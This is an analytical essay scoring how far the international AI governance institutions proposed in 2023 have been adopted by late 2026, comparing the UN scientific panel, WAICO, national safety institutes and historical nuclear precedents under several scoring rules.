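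The bodies differ most clearly on the third question. After the US administration changed, CAISI renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the new commerce secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. This is normal for a government agency, and the new agreements may well be better. But other countries, which may depend on the same models, had no say in the change. One member of an international project could not have rewritten its agenda so easily.

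National institutes therefore substitute well for the project's published research and badly for its shared control.

### Three treatments of national bodies

These are the author's marks for safety research:

| Criterion | Evaluation network | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function performed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| International membership | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Mandate | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
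| Resources | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Actual operation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Mean** | **0.5** | **0.8** | **0.5** |
| **Minimum** | **0** | **0** | **0** |

The network's membership mark would be 0.5 with or without the United States, because China is absent. Its resources mark is the most debatable. The UN scientific panel got 0.5 for resources with borrowed staff, but it has a secretariat assigned to it, whereas the people who do the network's work do it for their own institutes. A generous scorer could ignore this difference and raise the network's mean to 0.6. The mean would fall to 0.4 if a stricter scorer lowered the mandate mark to 0 on the grounds that a forum has no duty to do research.

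CAISI loses marks for function and mandate because it mainly evaluates models for national security risks. The British institute gets full marks for both because it also develops ways to reduce the risks. Its £66 million a year may fall short of the "ambitious scale" Ho and colleagues had in mind, since CERN spends more than a billion Swiss francs a year. Lowering the function mark to reflect this would bring the British institute's score to 0.7. Raising its membership mark to 0.5 because of the Alignment Project's foreign partners would bring its score to 0.9.

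The network includes several countries, but its minimum is 0 because it has no resources. The British institute has ample resources, but its minimum is also 0 because it involves only one country. Combining the best marks from each would give a mean of 0.9, but the scoring rule does not allow this. The network's other nine members do not control the institute's budget or take part in most of its research, so their membership cannot count towards that work.

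The scoring method multiplies a national body's mean by a weight of 0, one-half or 1, then takes the highest score. The baseline must follow the same rule because Britain had already announced funding for its Foundation Model Taskforce by July 2023. The taskforce gets 0.5 each for function, mandate and resources and 0 for membership and operation, a mean of 0.3.

| Treatment | Best body now | Mean | Range | Minimum | Mean in July 2023 | Gain |
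|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International bodies only | Evaluation network | 0.5 | 0.4–0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| National bodies at half credit | Evaluation network | 0.5 | 0.4–0.6 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| National bodies at full credit | UK AI Security Institute | 0.8 | 0.7–0.9 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.71 |

Giving national bodies half credit does not change the current score, because the British institute then scores 0.4, below the network's 0.5. It does reduce the gain, because the taskforce raises the baseline. The British institute would overtake the network only if national bodies had a weight above 0.625.

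The score rises to 0.8 at full credit mainly because of resources, where the British institute is a whole mark ahead of the network. The institute is also half a mark ahead on both function and mandate, and only half a mark behind on membership. Membership is the reason to exclude national bodies, but it makes up only a fifth of the mean, so a body with no foreign members can still score 0.8. The headline score uses the first treatment because the 2023 model required the project to be international.

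## Late adoption and the question of cause

The scores so far describe the world on 6 December 2026. Some of the bodies were only months old by then, and WAICO still needed two ratifications. A score of 0 then could mean that governments had rejected a proposal, or only that they had not yet acted on it.

### Not yet adopted or rejected

Statisticians who study waiting times often face the same problem. If a medical trial ends after five years and a patient is still alive, the researchers know only that the patient survived for at least five years. They call this observation "right-censored" because the unknown part lies to the right of the cut-off on a timeline. It would be wrong to record five years as the full survival time or to assume that the patient will never die.

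A 2023 proposal that no body carries out today is censored in the same way. More than 40 months have passed since it was made, and it could be adopted after 50 months, after 50 years or never. Rejection is different because it leaves evidence. A proposal counts as rejected only if someone with the power to create the body has formally refused, for example by vetoing it. Silence and hostile speeches are not enough. Any other proposal with a score of 0 counts as pending.

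An international inspectorate for AI is pending by this rule, because the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a temporary group of 39 experts, deferred the question of whether to create a new agency. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), did not recommend one "currently". The members thought that nobody had yet made the case for an agency with monitoring and enforcement powers, and that governments had little appetite for an expensive new organization. But they listed developments that might change their minds, including the prospect of uncontrollable AI systems and signs of "superintelligence".

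"Pending" can be too generous a label, since a proposal could keep it indefinitely, so it helps to estimate how long adoption should take. The interim version of *Governing AI for Humanity* (UN AI Advisory Body, 2023) gave possible times for setting up each function: 6 to 12 months for scientific assessment, 12 to 24 for standards and capacity building, and more than 36 for monitoring and enforcement. The Advisory Body launched it on 21 December 2023, so 36 months will have passed about two weeks after the cut-off date. By this estimate, it is too early to call the lack of a global monitor a failure.

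### Five dates for the UN panel

Someone who asks when the UN adopted a scientific panel could mean any of five dates:

- **Proposal:** someone publishes the design.
- **Political endorsement:** those who could create the body agree to it in principle.
- **Legal creation:** the founding document takes effect.
- **First meeting:** the members start work.
- **First output:** the body publishes or supplies something.

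The score depends mainly on legal creation, which affects the mark for mandate, and on the first meeting and first output, which affect the mark for operation.

The lags below run from calendar month to calendar month, with the 2023 taxonomy as the proposal.

| Stage | Event | Date | Months since the taxonomy | Months since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Taxonomy published | July 2023 | 0 | – |
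| Political endorsement | Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | 14 | 14 |
| Legal creation | General Assembly resolution | August 2025 | 25 | 11 |
| First meeting | Online meeting of the 40 members | March 2026 | 32 | 7 |
| First output | Preliminary report | July 2026 | 36 | 4 |

The Global Digital Compact is an agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted at a summit. The Advisory Body worked between the first two stages. It started on 26 October 2023, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, and released its final report on 19 September 2024.

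Governments took 25 of the 36 months to legally establish the panel. This partly supports the argument in *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), by the American think tank AEI, that international bodies built on consensus are ill-suited to fast-changing technology. But the negotiations were slower than the panel itself. Recruitment explains much of the seven-month gap after the resolution, since the United Nations took applications until 31 October 2025 and the General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026.

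The Advisory Body gave an estimate of 6 to 12 months without specifying a starting point, so whether the panel was late depends on the date chosen. The panel was legally created 20 months after the interim report, which would be late, but 11 months after the Compact, which would be on time.

The individual dates are also less certain than they look. Ho and colleagues discussed early versions of their work at seminars in September 2022 and June 2023, so their ideas were circulating before publication. In *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres welcomed the panel's members to a virtual first meeting in March 2026, but the following month *Putting humans at the centre* (Lennon and Mohamed, 2026) described the first in-person meeting as still to come. A timeline in UN Geneva's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* places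 the panel's warning about catastrophic harm in June 2026, although the panel released its report on 1 July. The table uses the date of the first meeting of any kind and the date of publication. Other choices would change a lag by a month or so, which matters only when a cut-off falls between the possible dates.

### The verdict at four cut-off dates

The author scored the panel as it stood at the end of each year and on 6 December 2026:

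| Cut-off | What existed | Function | Membership | Mandate | Resources | Operation | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Proposals only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2024 | A commitment in the Compact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| End of 2025 | A resolution, but no members | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 6 December 2026 | A working panel with a preliminary report | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

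The Compact was a real step, but it adds nothing to the score because the criteria apply to bodies and none existed yet. The 0 for 2024 should therefore have a label such as "endorsed" beside it.

The jump in 2025 came from a single resolution. In 2026 the panel gained members, a secretariat and a report, but its mean rose by only 0.1. One reason is that the panel lost half a mark for membership because the United States voted against the list of members. The minimum rose from 0 to 0.5, which better reflects what changed that year.

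Governments took the UN panel from nothing to a fairly complete institution in under two years, but the best score for its function, building consensus, barely moved. The Global Partnership on AI already scored 0.6 for that function in July 2023. If its marks stayed the same after it joined forces with the OECD, the best score was 0.6 at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and is 0.7 now.

The UN AI Advisory Body was another candidate in 2023. It described itself as "in a way the start" of an expert-led assessment process. Its members served in a personal capacity, as the panel's do, and it surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries about risks for its final report. The author gives it no credit as a scientific commission because its main task was to recommend how to govern AI. It was also temporary.

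### The Atomic Development Authority and the IAEA

Three years is a short time in which to judge whether a proposed international institution was adopted. The verdict on a proposal can change greatly over decades, as it did for the Atomic Development Authority. American officials proposed it in 1946, and Ho and colleagues list it among their precedents.

The authority would have owned or managed the dangerous stages of nuclear work everywhere, from mining uranium to producing material for bombs. It would also have licensed and inspected safer activities. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the UN in June 1946, added that violators would face penalties no country could veto. The Soviet Union opposed the plan and vetoed it in the Security Council in 1948. In July 1949 the UN commission discussing it suspended its work, and a month later the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb.

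President Eisenhower proposed a more modest agency in December 1953, and the IAEA opened in 1957. Its first safeguards system, from 1961, applied only to particular facilities and materials. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force from March 1970, required member states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The IAEA approved the standard terms for those safeguards in 1971.

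For this comparison the frontier states are the United States and the Soviet Union. The author's scores compare what existed at the end of each year with the 1946 proposal:

| Criterion | 1949 | 1957 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function performed | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| International membership | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mandate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Resources | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Actual operation | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Mean** | **0** | **0.7** | **0.8** |

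A scorer in 1949 would have written "rejected" next to the 0, and the Soviet veto would have justified that label. Eight years later, the United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to an agency that could inspect nuclear plants. The Soviet Union had rejected one design, and no one could have inferred from that whether it would accept another.

A scorer in 1957 would have found that the International Atomic Energy Agency had inspection powers but had not yet used them. Even 1970 would have been slightly too early to score it, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty had created the duty to accept full safeguards but the standard agreement did not exist yet. According to the UN AI Advisory Body, 182 states have now signed such agreements.

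The author treats the IAEA as a different institution that took over part of the Atomic Development Authority's intended work, rather than as a late adoption of the 1946 plan. The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities and promotes peaceful uses, as the authority was supposed to do. But the American officials who designed the authority wanted international ownership because they did not trust inspection alone to keep nationally owned plants peaceful. The IAEA relies on inspecting plants that it does not own, and the treaty lets the recognized nuclear powers keep their weapons. This difference is hard to see in a mean of 0.8, because international ownership affects only the function and mandate marks.

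Another part of the idea, pooling nuclear fuel, took even longer. The IAEA's statute let it hold nuclear material for its members, but the Advisory Body notes that pooling did not go as planned. The IAEA's fuel bank in Kazakhstan received its first uranium in 2019, 73 years after the original proposal.

If governments create an AI inspectorate in 2040, its supporters will probably describe it as fulfilling proposals from the 2020s. A scorer should compare it with those proposals feature by feature, as with the IAEA, rather than assume that any later institution in the same field implements the same idea.

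### Other possible sources of the UN panel

Even a close match would not show that the taxonomy caused the panel, because many people had proposed something similar.

In 2018, Nicolas Miailhe had already used *Our World*, a site run by the United Nations University, to call for an intergovernmental panel on AI. In March 2023, Martin Rees and two co-authors urged the G20 to set up a panel on technological change. Two months later, an article in *Nature* proposed an IPCC-like body for digital technology. Ho and colleagues cite the first two proposals.

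The UN traces the panel to the Secretary-General's 2020 roadmap for digital cooperation, which proposed an advisory body on AI. The UN did not form one until October 2023. AEI describes the steps from the roadmap through the Advisory Body and the Compact to the 2025 resolution. If this account is right, the process that led to the panel was on the UN's agenda three years before the taxonomy.

A rival design appeared the day after the Advisory Body began work. *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023), published through the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, proposed a body inspired by the IPCC that would assess AI capabilities and risks without making policy. Its co-authors included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The proposed panel would have concentrated on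 safety and security and left other subjects to other forums. It would also have had a stable funding base, which the UN panel still lacks.

WAICO has a different official origin. Xinhua reported that Guterres called it a "natural development" of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping launched in October 2023. The initiative came three months after the taxonomy, so the taxonomy may have influenced it, but the timing is the only evidence for this. The official account also has weaknesses, since Guterres was a guest at a conference in China and the host government benefits if people see a new international organization as its president's idea. Still, China proposed WAICO, hosts it and was the first to ratify its agreement, so the general claim that WAICO originated in China is hard to doubt.

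### Four tests of influence

Researchers can test claims like these by process tracing: they follow the steps between a suspected cause and an outcome, and ask what evidence each step would have left if the cause had worked. Four kinds of evidence are useful for a proposed institution: citations in the drafting papers, distinctive features that the drafters copied, testimony from participants, and a judgement about what would have happened anyway.

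A similarity between the taxonomy and the panel is stronger evidence of influence the less likely it would be without that influence. As an invented example, suppose a scorer starts with a 20% chance that the taxonomy influenced the panel, which is odds of 1 to 4. Both designs borrow from the IPCC. If that is 90% likely with influence and 80% likely without it, the odds rise by a factor of only 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, and the probability rises to 22%. If the panel had also copied an unusual detail, that might be 50% likely with influence and 5% likely without it. Starting from the same 20%, this detail alone would raise the odds tenfold, to 2.5 to 1, and the probability to 71%. An unusual shared detail would therefore be much stronger evidence than the shared use of the IPCC, which barely changes the estimate.

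When the Advisory Body recommended a panel, it named the IPCC and three other scientific bodies as precedents, but not the taxonomy. The interim report refers to "a survey of existing research on AI governance" without listing that research in the passage. There is one indirect link. *AI Global Governance* (Canales, McDonald and Barber, 2024), a study written for two civil society groups to inform the Advisory Body's work, cites the taxonomy in a footnote as one of five earlier publications. But the study dates from April 2024, four months after the interim report called for an assessment function similar to the IPCC's, so the footnote cannot explain that choice.

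**Distinctive features.** This table compares details of the UN panel with three possible sources:

| UN panel | Ho and colleagues, July 2023 | Suleyman and colleagues, October 2023 | Advisory Body, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers opportunities and risks | Yes | Safety and security only | Yes |
| 40 members | No number | No number | 30 to 50 |
| Three-year terms | Not specified | Not specified | Panel to run for 3 to 5 years at first |
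| Members serve in a personal capacity | A buffer from policymakers | Independence, but no rule on status | Yes |
| Annual report | No timetable | "Regularly" | Yes |
| ITU and UNESCO in the secretariat | Not specified | Not specified | Yes |

The panel matches the Advisory Body's design on small details that the other two proposals do not mention, which is fairly strong evidence that the Advisory Body shaped the resolution. Governments did leave out the quarterly digests it had proposed on uses of AI for development. The panel resembles the taxonomy's proposal only in general ways, most of which could have come from the IPCC.

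The Advisory Body's influence on the Compact is harder to establish. Its final report appeared in the same month as the Compact, so it could not have started the negotiations, which were under way by April 2024. Any earlier influence must have come through the interim report or the group's meetings with governments. The group had opportunities to influence member states when it presented the interim report to them on 12 January 2024 and updated them in March and April.

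Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel "the direct product" of the Advisory Body's recommendation. This fits the other evidence, although UN offices can be expected to favour a UN origin. Oweke's account is more useful because Oweke took part in the negotiations and described their failures as well as their successes. Oweke credits neither the taxonomy nor any other academic proposal. The disputes over governments' role in the panel suggest that bargaining explains much of the final text, including some of its gaps.

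Without the taxonomy, the UN would still have had the 2020 plan for an advisory body, the IPCC as a model and several earlier calls for a panel. Political interest in AI would still have surged after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The author thinks the panel would probably exist in much the same form. The 2025 resolution is harder to imagine without the Advisory Body, though governments might have reached a similar design in another way.

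The author judges from this evidence that the taxonomy may have influenced the panel, but this is unproven, and that the Advisory Body probably did. A citation in an early draft of the Compact, or a negotiator who remembered using the paper, would change the judgement about the taxonomy.

### Yoshua Bengio's three roles

Yoshua Bengio is the most obvious link between the taxonomy and later institutions. He co-wrote the paper and went on to chair the International AI Safety Report and co-chair the UN panel.

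Bengio's role as co-chair cannot explain the panel's creation. The panel's members elected him and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs on 3 March 2026, six months after the General Assembly had settled the panel's design. As co-chair, he could shape only the panel's later work.

Earlier contacts are more promising as evidence of influence. The Advisory Body held a consultation with Bengio's institute, Mila, on 14 February 2024. Its final report then advised the panel to build on the International AI Safety Report, which Britain had commissioned and Bengio was chairing. This shows that the safety report influenced the Advisory Body's plans, but not that the taxonomy, which eleven people wrote, also influenced them.

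The other possibility is that proposals and official bodies draw on the same small group of people. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, co-wrote the Carnegie proposal and was one of the Advisory Body's two rapporteurs. James Manyika, a senior Google executive, co-chaired the Advisory Body, and three of the taxonomy's authors worked at Google DeepMind. Bengio had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and would have been a natural choice for an AI panel even without the taxonomy.

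One way to tell whether the overlap reflects influence or just a small pool of experts is to check whether the person involved in both efforts carried a specific idea from one to the other. The taxonomy suggested that the commission might write a founding "Conceptual Framework", as a similar panel on biodiversity did. The overlap would be much stronger evidence of influence if records of the Mila consultation showed Bengio recommending such a framework and the Advisory Body had then adopted it. But the Advisory Body's recommendation does not include one.

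### Why delay makes influence harder to trace

A later cut-off allows more time for governments to adopt a proposal, but also for other events to cause the adoption. The IAEA opened eleven years after the 1946 proposal for an Atomic Development Authority. In that time the Soviet Union and Britain built atomic bombs, the superpowers tested hydrogen bombs, Stalin died and Eisenhower made a new proposal. Any of these could explain the IAEA at least as well as the 1946 proposal does.

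The UN panel took a little over two years to create. In that time, the Carnegie proposal, the Advisory Body's two reports and the first edition of the International AI Safety Report came out. Each could have influenced the negotiators, and each may have borrowed from the taxonomy, so the paper could have influenced the panel indirectly, through one or more of these documents.

Quick adoption doesn't prove that a proposal was the cause either. Governments requested the International AI Safety Report at the Bletchley summit, only four months after the taxonomy paper came out, so fewer other things could have caused the request. But Britain had announced the summit in June 2023, a month before the paper. When adoption is quick, the scorer needs to check whether planning began before the proposal.

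Evidence of influence also gets harder to collect over time, because negotiators change jobs and forget which papers they read. The drafts of the Compact and the 2025 resolution are the best place to look for traces of the taxonomy, and the people who wrote those drafts can still be interviewed.

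## How the verdict changes with the scoring rule

On the same evidence, one scoring rule gives three of the four institutions full marks and another gives all four a 0. The author compared six rules:

| Rule | How it works |
|---|---|
| Name | 1 if an AI body with members or partners in several countries uses the proposal's main noun (Commission, Organization, Collaborative or Project), whatever the body does; otherwise 0 |
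| Function | The mean of the five criteria for the best international body, under any name |
| All features | 1 if a body has full marks on all five criteria; otherwise 0 |
| National bodies | The function rule, with national bodies at full credit |
| Gain | The improvement since July 2023 as a share of the room for improvement |
| End of 2024 | The function rule, with a cut-off of 31 December 2024 |

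The earlier sections use the function rule as their main rule. Two of the institutions have more than one function, so the score for each is an average across all its functions, including the optional ones.

| Institution | Name | Function | All features | National bodies | Gain | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | 1 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
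| Frontier AI Collaborative | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| AI Safety Project | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The three full marks in the name column come from ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, WAICO and Britain's Alignment Project. The Commission scored 0 for sharing the proposal's function, and WAICO is not yet in force. Nobody has used any of the four full names, so requiring an exact match would turn the whole column to 0. Nicknames can be a better guide to the right body. AEI notes that both critics and supporters call the UN panel an "IPCC for AI", which would lead a scorer to it.

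### One row in full

The governance organization has the most functions, so its row takes the most work. WAICO gives it a 1 for name. It gets a 0 for all features because no body has full marks on every criterion for any of its functions. This table shows the other four calculations:

| Function | Function rule | National bodies | Gain | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set standards | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
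| Support implementation | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Monitor compliance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Control inputs | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **0.60** | **0.78** | **0.38** | **0.55** |

Counting national bodies changes the result only for the last function. American controls on chip exports score 0 for membership, 0.5 for function because they cover chips but not data, and 1 on each of the other three criteria. For the other functions, a national regulator could not outscore the bodies already listed, because it would lose a full point for membership.

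By the end of 2024 the EU had passed its AI Act, but it had not published its code of practice and could not yet enforce the rules for general-purpose models, so it loses half a mark for operation on both implementation and monitoring. The evaluation network also loses half a mark, because it was a month old and had run only one joint exercise. EuroHPC, then the best access body, loses half a mark because its AI factories were still in preparation. For consensus building, the Global Partnership on AI still had the best score, 0.6.

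The gain depends on whether the scorer averages across functions before or after calculating it. The table shows the average of the four functions' gains. If the scorer averages the scores first, the governance organization rises from 0.225 in 2023 to 0.6 now, and its gain is 0.48 instead of 0.38. Averaging the gains treats each function as a separate task with its own room for improvement, which fits the decision to score functions separately.

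### Which results hold

The ranking of the four institutions depends on the scoring rule. The name and all-features rules produce too many ties to rank them. Under the other four rules, the commission comes first twice, third once and last once. It scores poorly on gain because the Global Partnership on AI was already doing similar work in 2023.

The governance organization ranks second under all four rules. It and the safety project always rank above the Collaborative, while the order of every other pair reverses under at least one rule.

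The gain measures change, so it is best left out when comparing how much each institution's level of adoption varies between scoring rules. Under the other three rules, the safety project's score varies most, from 0.40 to 0.80. Most of that spread comes from how the rules treat international membership. The best score falls from the British institute's 0.8 to the evaluation network's 0.5 when membership is a condition of entry instead of one criterion among five. The network's lower mark for operation in 2024 accounts for the other 0.1 of the spread.

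*Signals in the Noise*, a 2026 paper on detecting loss of control over AI, says that the British institute has gained access to models that no other independent body has, but that safety institutes "cannot compel the access or the action" that the most serious cases would require. This doesn't limit research much, since cooperation with developers may be enough, but the 0.8 would be seriously misleading if somebody used it as evidence that the institute could act as an inspectorate.

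### Dropping the optional functions

The choice of functions affects the order at least as much as the choice of rule. These are the scores under the function rule:

| Institution | All functions | Without input control | Required functions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
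| AI Safety Project | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Without input control, the governance organization moves from second place to first, so one blank cell determines whether the world has done better at science or at rules. The organization also comes first at the end of 2024, with 0.73, and ties with the safety project on both gain and the national-bodies rule. There is a reasonable case for dropping input control, since Ho and colleagues barely discuss it when they describe the organization.

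Removing the other optional functions changes the Collaborative's score the most. The score doubles because developing frontier AI, on which the Collaborative gets 0, no longer makes up half the total. The Collaborative then scores higher than the safety project, which reverses one of the two comparisons that had held so far.

### Moving the doubtful marks

Several marks in the earlier sections could reasonably be half a point higher or lower. This table changes them one at a time:

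| Doubtful entry | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel, membership | 0.5 to 1 | Commission rises from 0.70 to 0.80 |
| UN panel, mandate | 1 to 0.5 | Commission falls to 0.60, unless the International AI Safety Report takes the panel's place |
| Evaluation network, resources | 0 to 0.5 | Safety project rises from 0.50 to 0.60 |
| Current AI, operation | 0.5 to 1 | Collaborative rises from 0.30 to 0.35 |
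| Current AI, function for developing frontier AI | 0 to 0.5 | Collaborative rises from 0.30 to 0.50 |
| EU, function for controlling inputs | 0 to 0.5 | Governance organization rises from 0.60 to 0.75 |

Most of these changes are small, and they produce ties more often than reversals. The last two are exceptions because a body gets no credit until its function mark is above 0. Once the EU's training-compute threshold counts as control of an input, the EU also gets credit for its legal powers, staff and membership. Half a point on one criterion then adds 0.6 to that function's score and puts the governance organization ahead of the commission.

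This condition makes the line between 0 and 0.5 on function the most important judgement in the whole exercise.

The commission's gain is also sensitive to the baseline. It falls to 0 if the Global Partnership's 2023 resources mark is half a point higher, and rises to 0.40 if the mark is half a point lower.

Depending on how the scorer settles the doubtful marks, the function rule gives the commission a score of 0.60 to 0.90, the governance organization 0.40 to 0.80, the safety project 0.40 to 0.60 and the Collaborative 0.25 to 0.55. The commission always stays ahead of the Collaborative, but every other pair could at least tie.

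### Published assessments

No published scorecard appears to compare the four 2023 institutions with the bodies that followed. The closest is in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, by Guey and colleagues, which scores fifteen instruments and institutions, giving one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. These points overlap with only some of the five criteria here, so the two scales can be compared but not merged.

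| Body | Points out of 5 | As a fraction | Author's score here |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 5 | 1.0 | 0.8 for standards |
| Council of Europe convention | 4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| UN panel and Global Dialogue | 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 for the panel, 0 for the Dialogue |
| G7 Hiroshima Process | 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 for standards |
| Evaluation network | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| WAICO | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 for standards |

The biggest gap is for the Council of Europe convention, which provides for most of the machinery but is not in force. WAICO is now a more extreme case. Guey and colleagues gave it a score of 1 in June 2026, before the founding agreement. That agreement provides for all five features, so the score would rise to 5 if provisions in a signed text were enough, but the agreement is not yet in force.

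Guey and colleagues also put the UN panel and the Global Dialogue in one row, which is reasonable for a map of institutions because one resolution created both. But a shared row would hide the difference between a body that assesses evidence and one that hosts discussions.

Chatham House, which doesn't assign scores, finds that there is no "single, coordinated global institution" to promote or research safer AI. This finding matches the safety project's score of 0 under the all-features rule. It is also compatible with the project's 0.5 under the function rule, because the evaluation network is a forum of separate institutes.

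*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) is harsher. It judges the new institutions by whether they examine systems already in use, such as those that allocate welfare or score children's risk, and finds that none has a mandate to do so. Ho and colleagues mention monitoring after deployment only as something a responsible developer might do, so such monitoring would be a ninth function on the common scale, and adding it would lower the total for nearly every body. The article's case is strong for everyday systems in poorer countries, though it wrongly describes the International AI Safety Report as the evaluation network's first report.

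Two surveys from early 2024 also forecast which institutions were likely. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) judged the options by whether they would help states coordinate and whether they had democratic procedures. It identified two kinds of obstacle: states see AI as a source of advantage over rivals, and existing international institutions are fragmented, slow to adapt and often overlapping.

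They thought an "IAEA for AI" would be unworkable in practice because it would need unprecedented powers, including access to private companies' work. They considered a few specialized bodies more realistic but feared these would cause further fragmentation. They preferred to improve coordination among existing institutions, perhaps with the OECD providing expert guidance as a stopgap.

Parts of this forecast have held up well. There is still no global inspectorate, and countries have been as slow to ratify the Council of Europe convention as Roberts and colleagues warned they might be. They were too pessimistic about the UN, where they saw "only a slim possibility" of creating several new institutions through a strong democratic procedure. The General Assembly created two by consensus the following year, although neither has much power.

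If they are right about what is desirable, a low score for a central institution could be good news. The function rule partly allows for this, because existing bodies can earn full credit. But it gives credit for better coordination between bodies only if those bodies meet the test for being scored together.

In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) expected a regime complex, meaning overlapping arrangements with different members and no central authority. They thought this would allow progress on several fronts without a treaty, but it could also leave gaps and let dissatisfied countries move to a forum that suits them better. Their prediction fits Geith's later report, in *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, that no central regulatory institution has emerged.

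When several bodies share a function, scoring only the best one will sometimes understate what they achieve together. Adding up their scores would be worse, because two forums that discuss the same subject are not equivalent to one that sets rules.

### The same world under other taxonomies

The four institutions proposed by Ho and colleagues are one way to divide up the subject. Two months after their paper, in September 2023, *International AI Institutions*, by Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, reviewed 47 proposals for new AI institutions and sorted them into seven models. (The Institute for Law & AI's web version counts 49.) All four institutions appear in the review, with the governance organization under two models.

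The scores below are the author's. Where a model covers functions from the 2023 taxonomy, its score is their average.

| Model | Proposals listed | Functions from the 2023 taxonomy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | 3 | Build consensus | 0.70 |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | 6 | None | 0.70 |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | 6 | Set standards; support implementation | 0.85 |
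| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | 16 | Monitor compliance; control inputs | 0.35 |
| Stabilization and emergency response | 2 | None | 0 |
| International joint research | 11 | Safety research; develop frontier AI | 0.25 |
| Distribution of benefits and access | 4 | Distribute and enable access | 0.60 |

The UN's Global Dialogue scores 0 as a governance organization because it only discusses standards, but it scores 0.7 under the second, political model. That model's purpose is to give states a place to debate and move towards shared norms, and the OECD describes the Dialogue as a platform for governments and others to convene. The Dialogue gets 1 each for membership and operation, but 0.5 each for function, mandate and resources because it has no role in setting norms and relies on UN staff.

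The fifth model covers early warning of AI emergencies and coordinated responses to them. One such proposal was a Geotechnology Stability Board, partly inspired by the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. No international body seems to have this job for AI. The UN panel's September brief explained an incident after it happened, which is closer to scientific assessment.

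National preparations also look weak. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) examined 24 countries on 22 indicators and found especially clear gaps in incident reporting, emergency response and cross-border exercises.

If adoption requires a score of at least 0.5, three of Ho and colleagues' four institutions (75%) qualify, compared with four of the seven models (57%). Raising the threshold to 0.6, which is not obviously better or worse, disqualifies the safety project and reverses the comparison, because the first share falls to 50% while the second stays at 57%.

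Weighting the models by how many proposals each attracted gives a third answer. The review's table has 48 entries for 47 proposals because the governance organization appears twice. Only 19 entries, or 40%, belong to models that score at least 0.5, since enforcement and joint research, which attracted more than half of the proposals, are two of the three lowest-scoring models. This does not mean that governments adopted 19 proposals.

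Other groups of four give different results. Klein and Patrick list scientific understanding, norms and standards, access to benefits, and collective security. The first three would pass at either threshold, which gives 75%, but collective security would fail, and the list has no separate item for safety research. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lists the three institutions in its title and a US-led public-private partnership of allies for frontier AI. Only domestic regulation clearly exists, so the share is 25%.

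"Three out of four" is therefore a poor summary of international AI governance, because the score depends on which four institutions a paper proposed, and ambitious proposals tend to score lower than cautious ones.

### Whether the numbers are too precise

A critic could fairly object that a score of 0.55 makes an average of judgements look like a measurement. One person assigned the marks, which have only three levels, and nobody has shown that going from no adoption to partial adoption is worth as much as going from partial to full. Guey and colleagues likewise concede that reasonable readers may differ on the scores they assigned, and they have not yet tested whether separate coders agree.

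Part of the objection can be tested. Suppose a partial mark is worth 0.25 or 0.75 instead of 0.5:

| Value of a partial mark | Commission | Governance organization | Collaborative | Safety project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

The scores change a lot, but the order stays the same. The value of 0.5 is arbitrary, but the commission's first place depends more on the list of functions.

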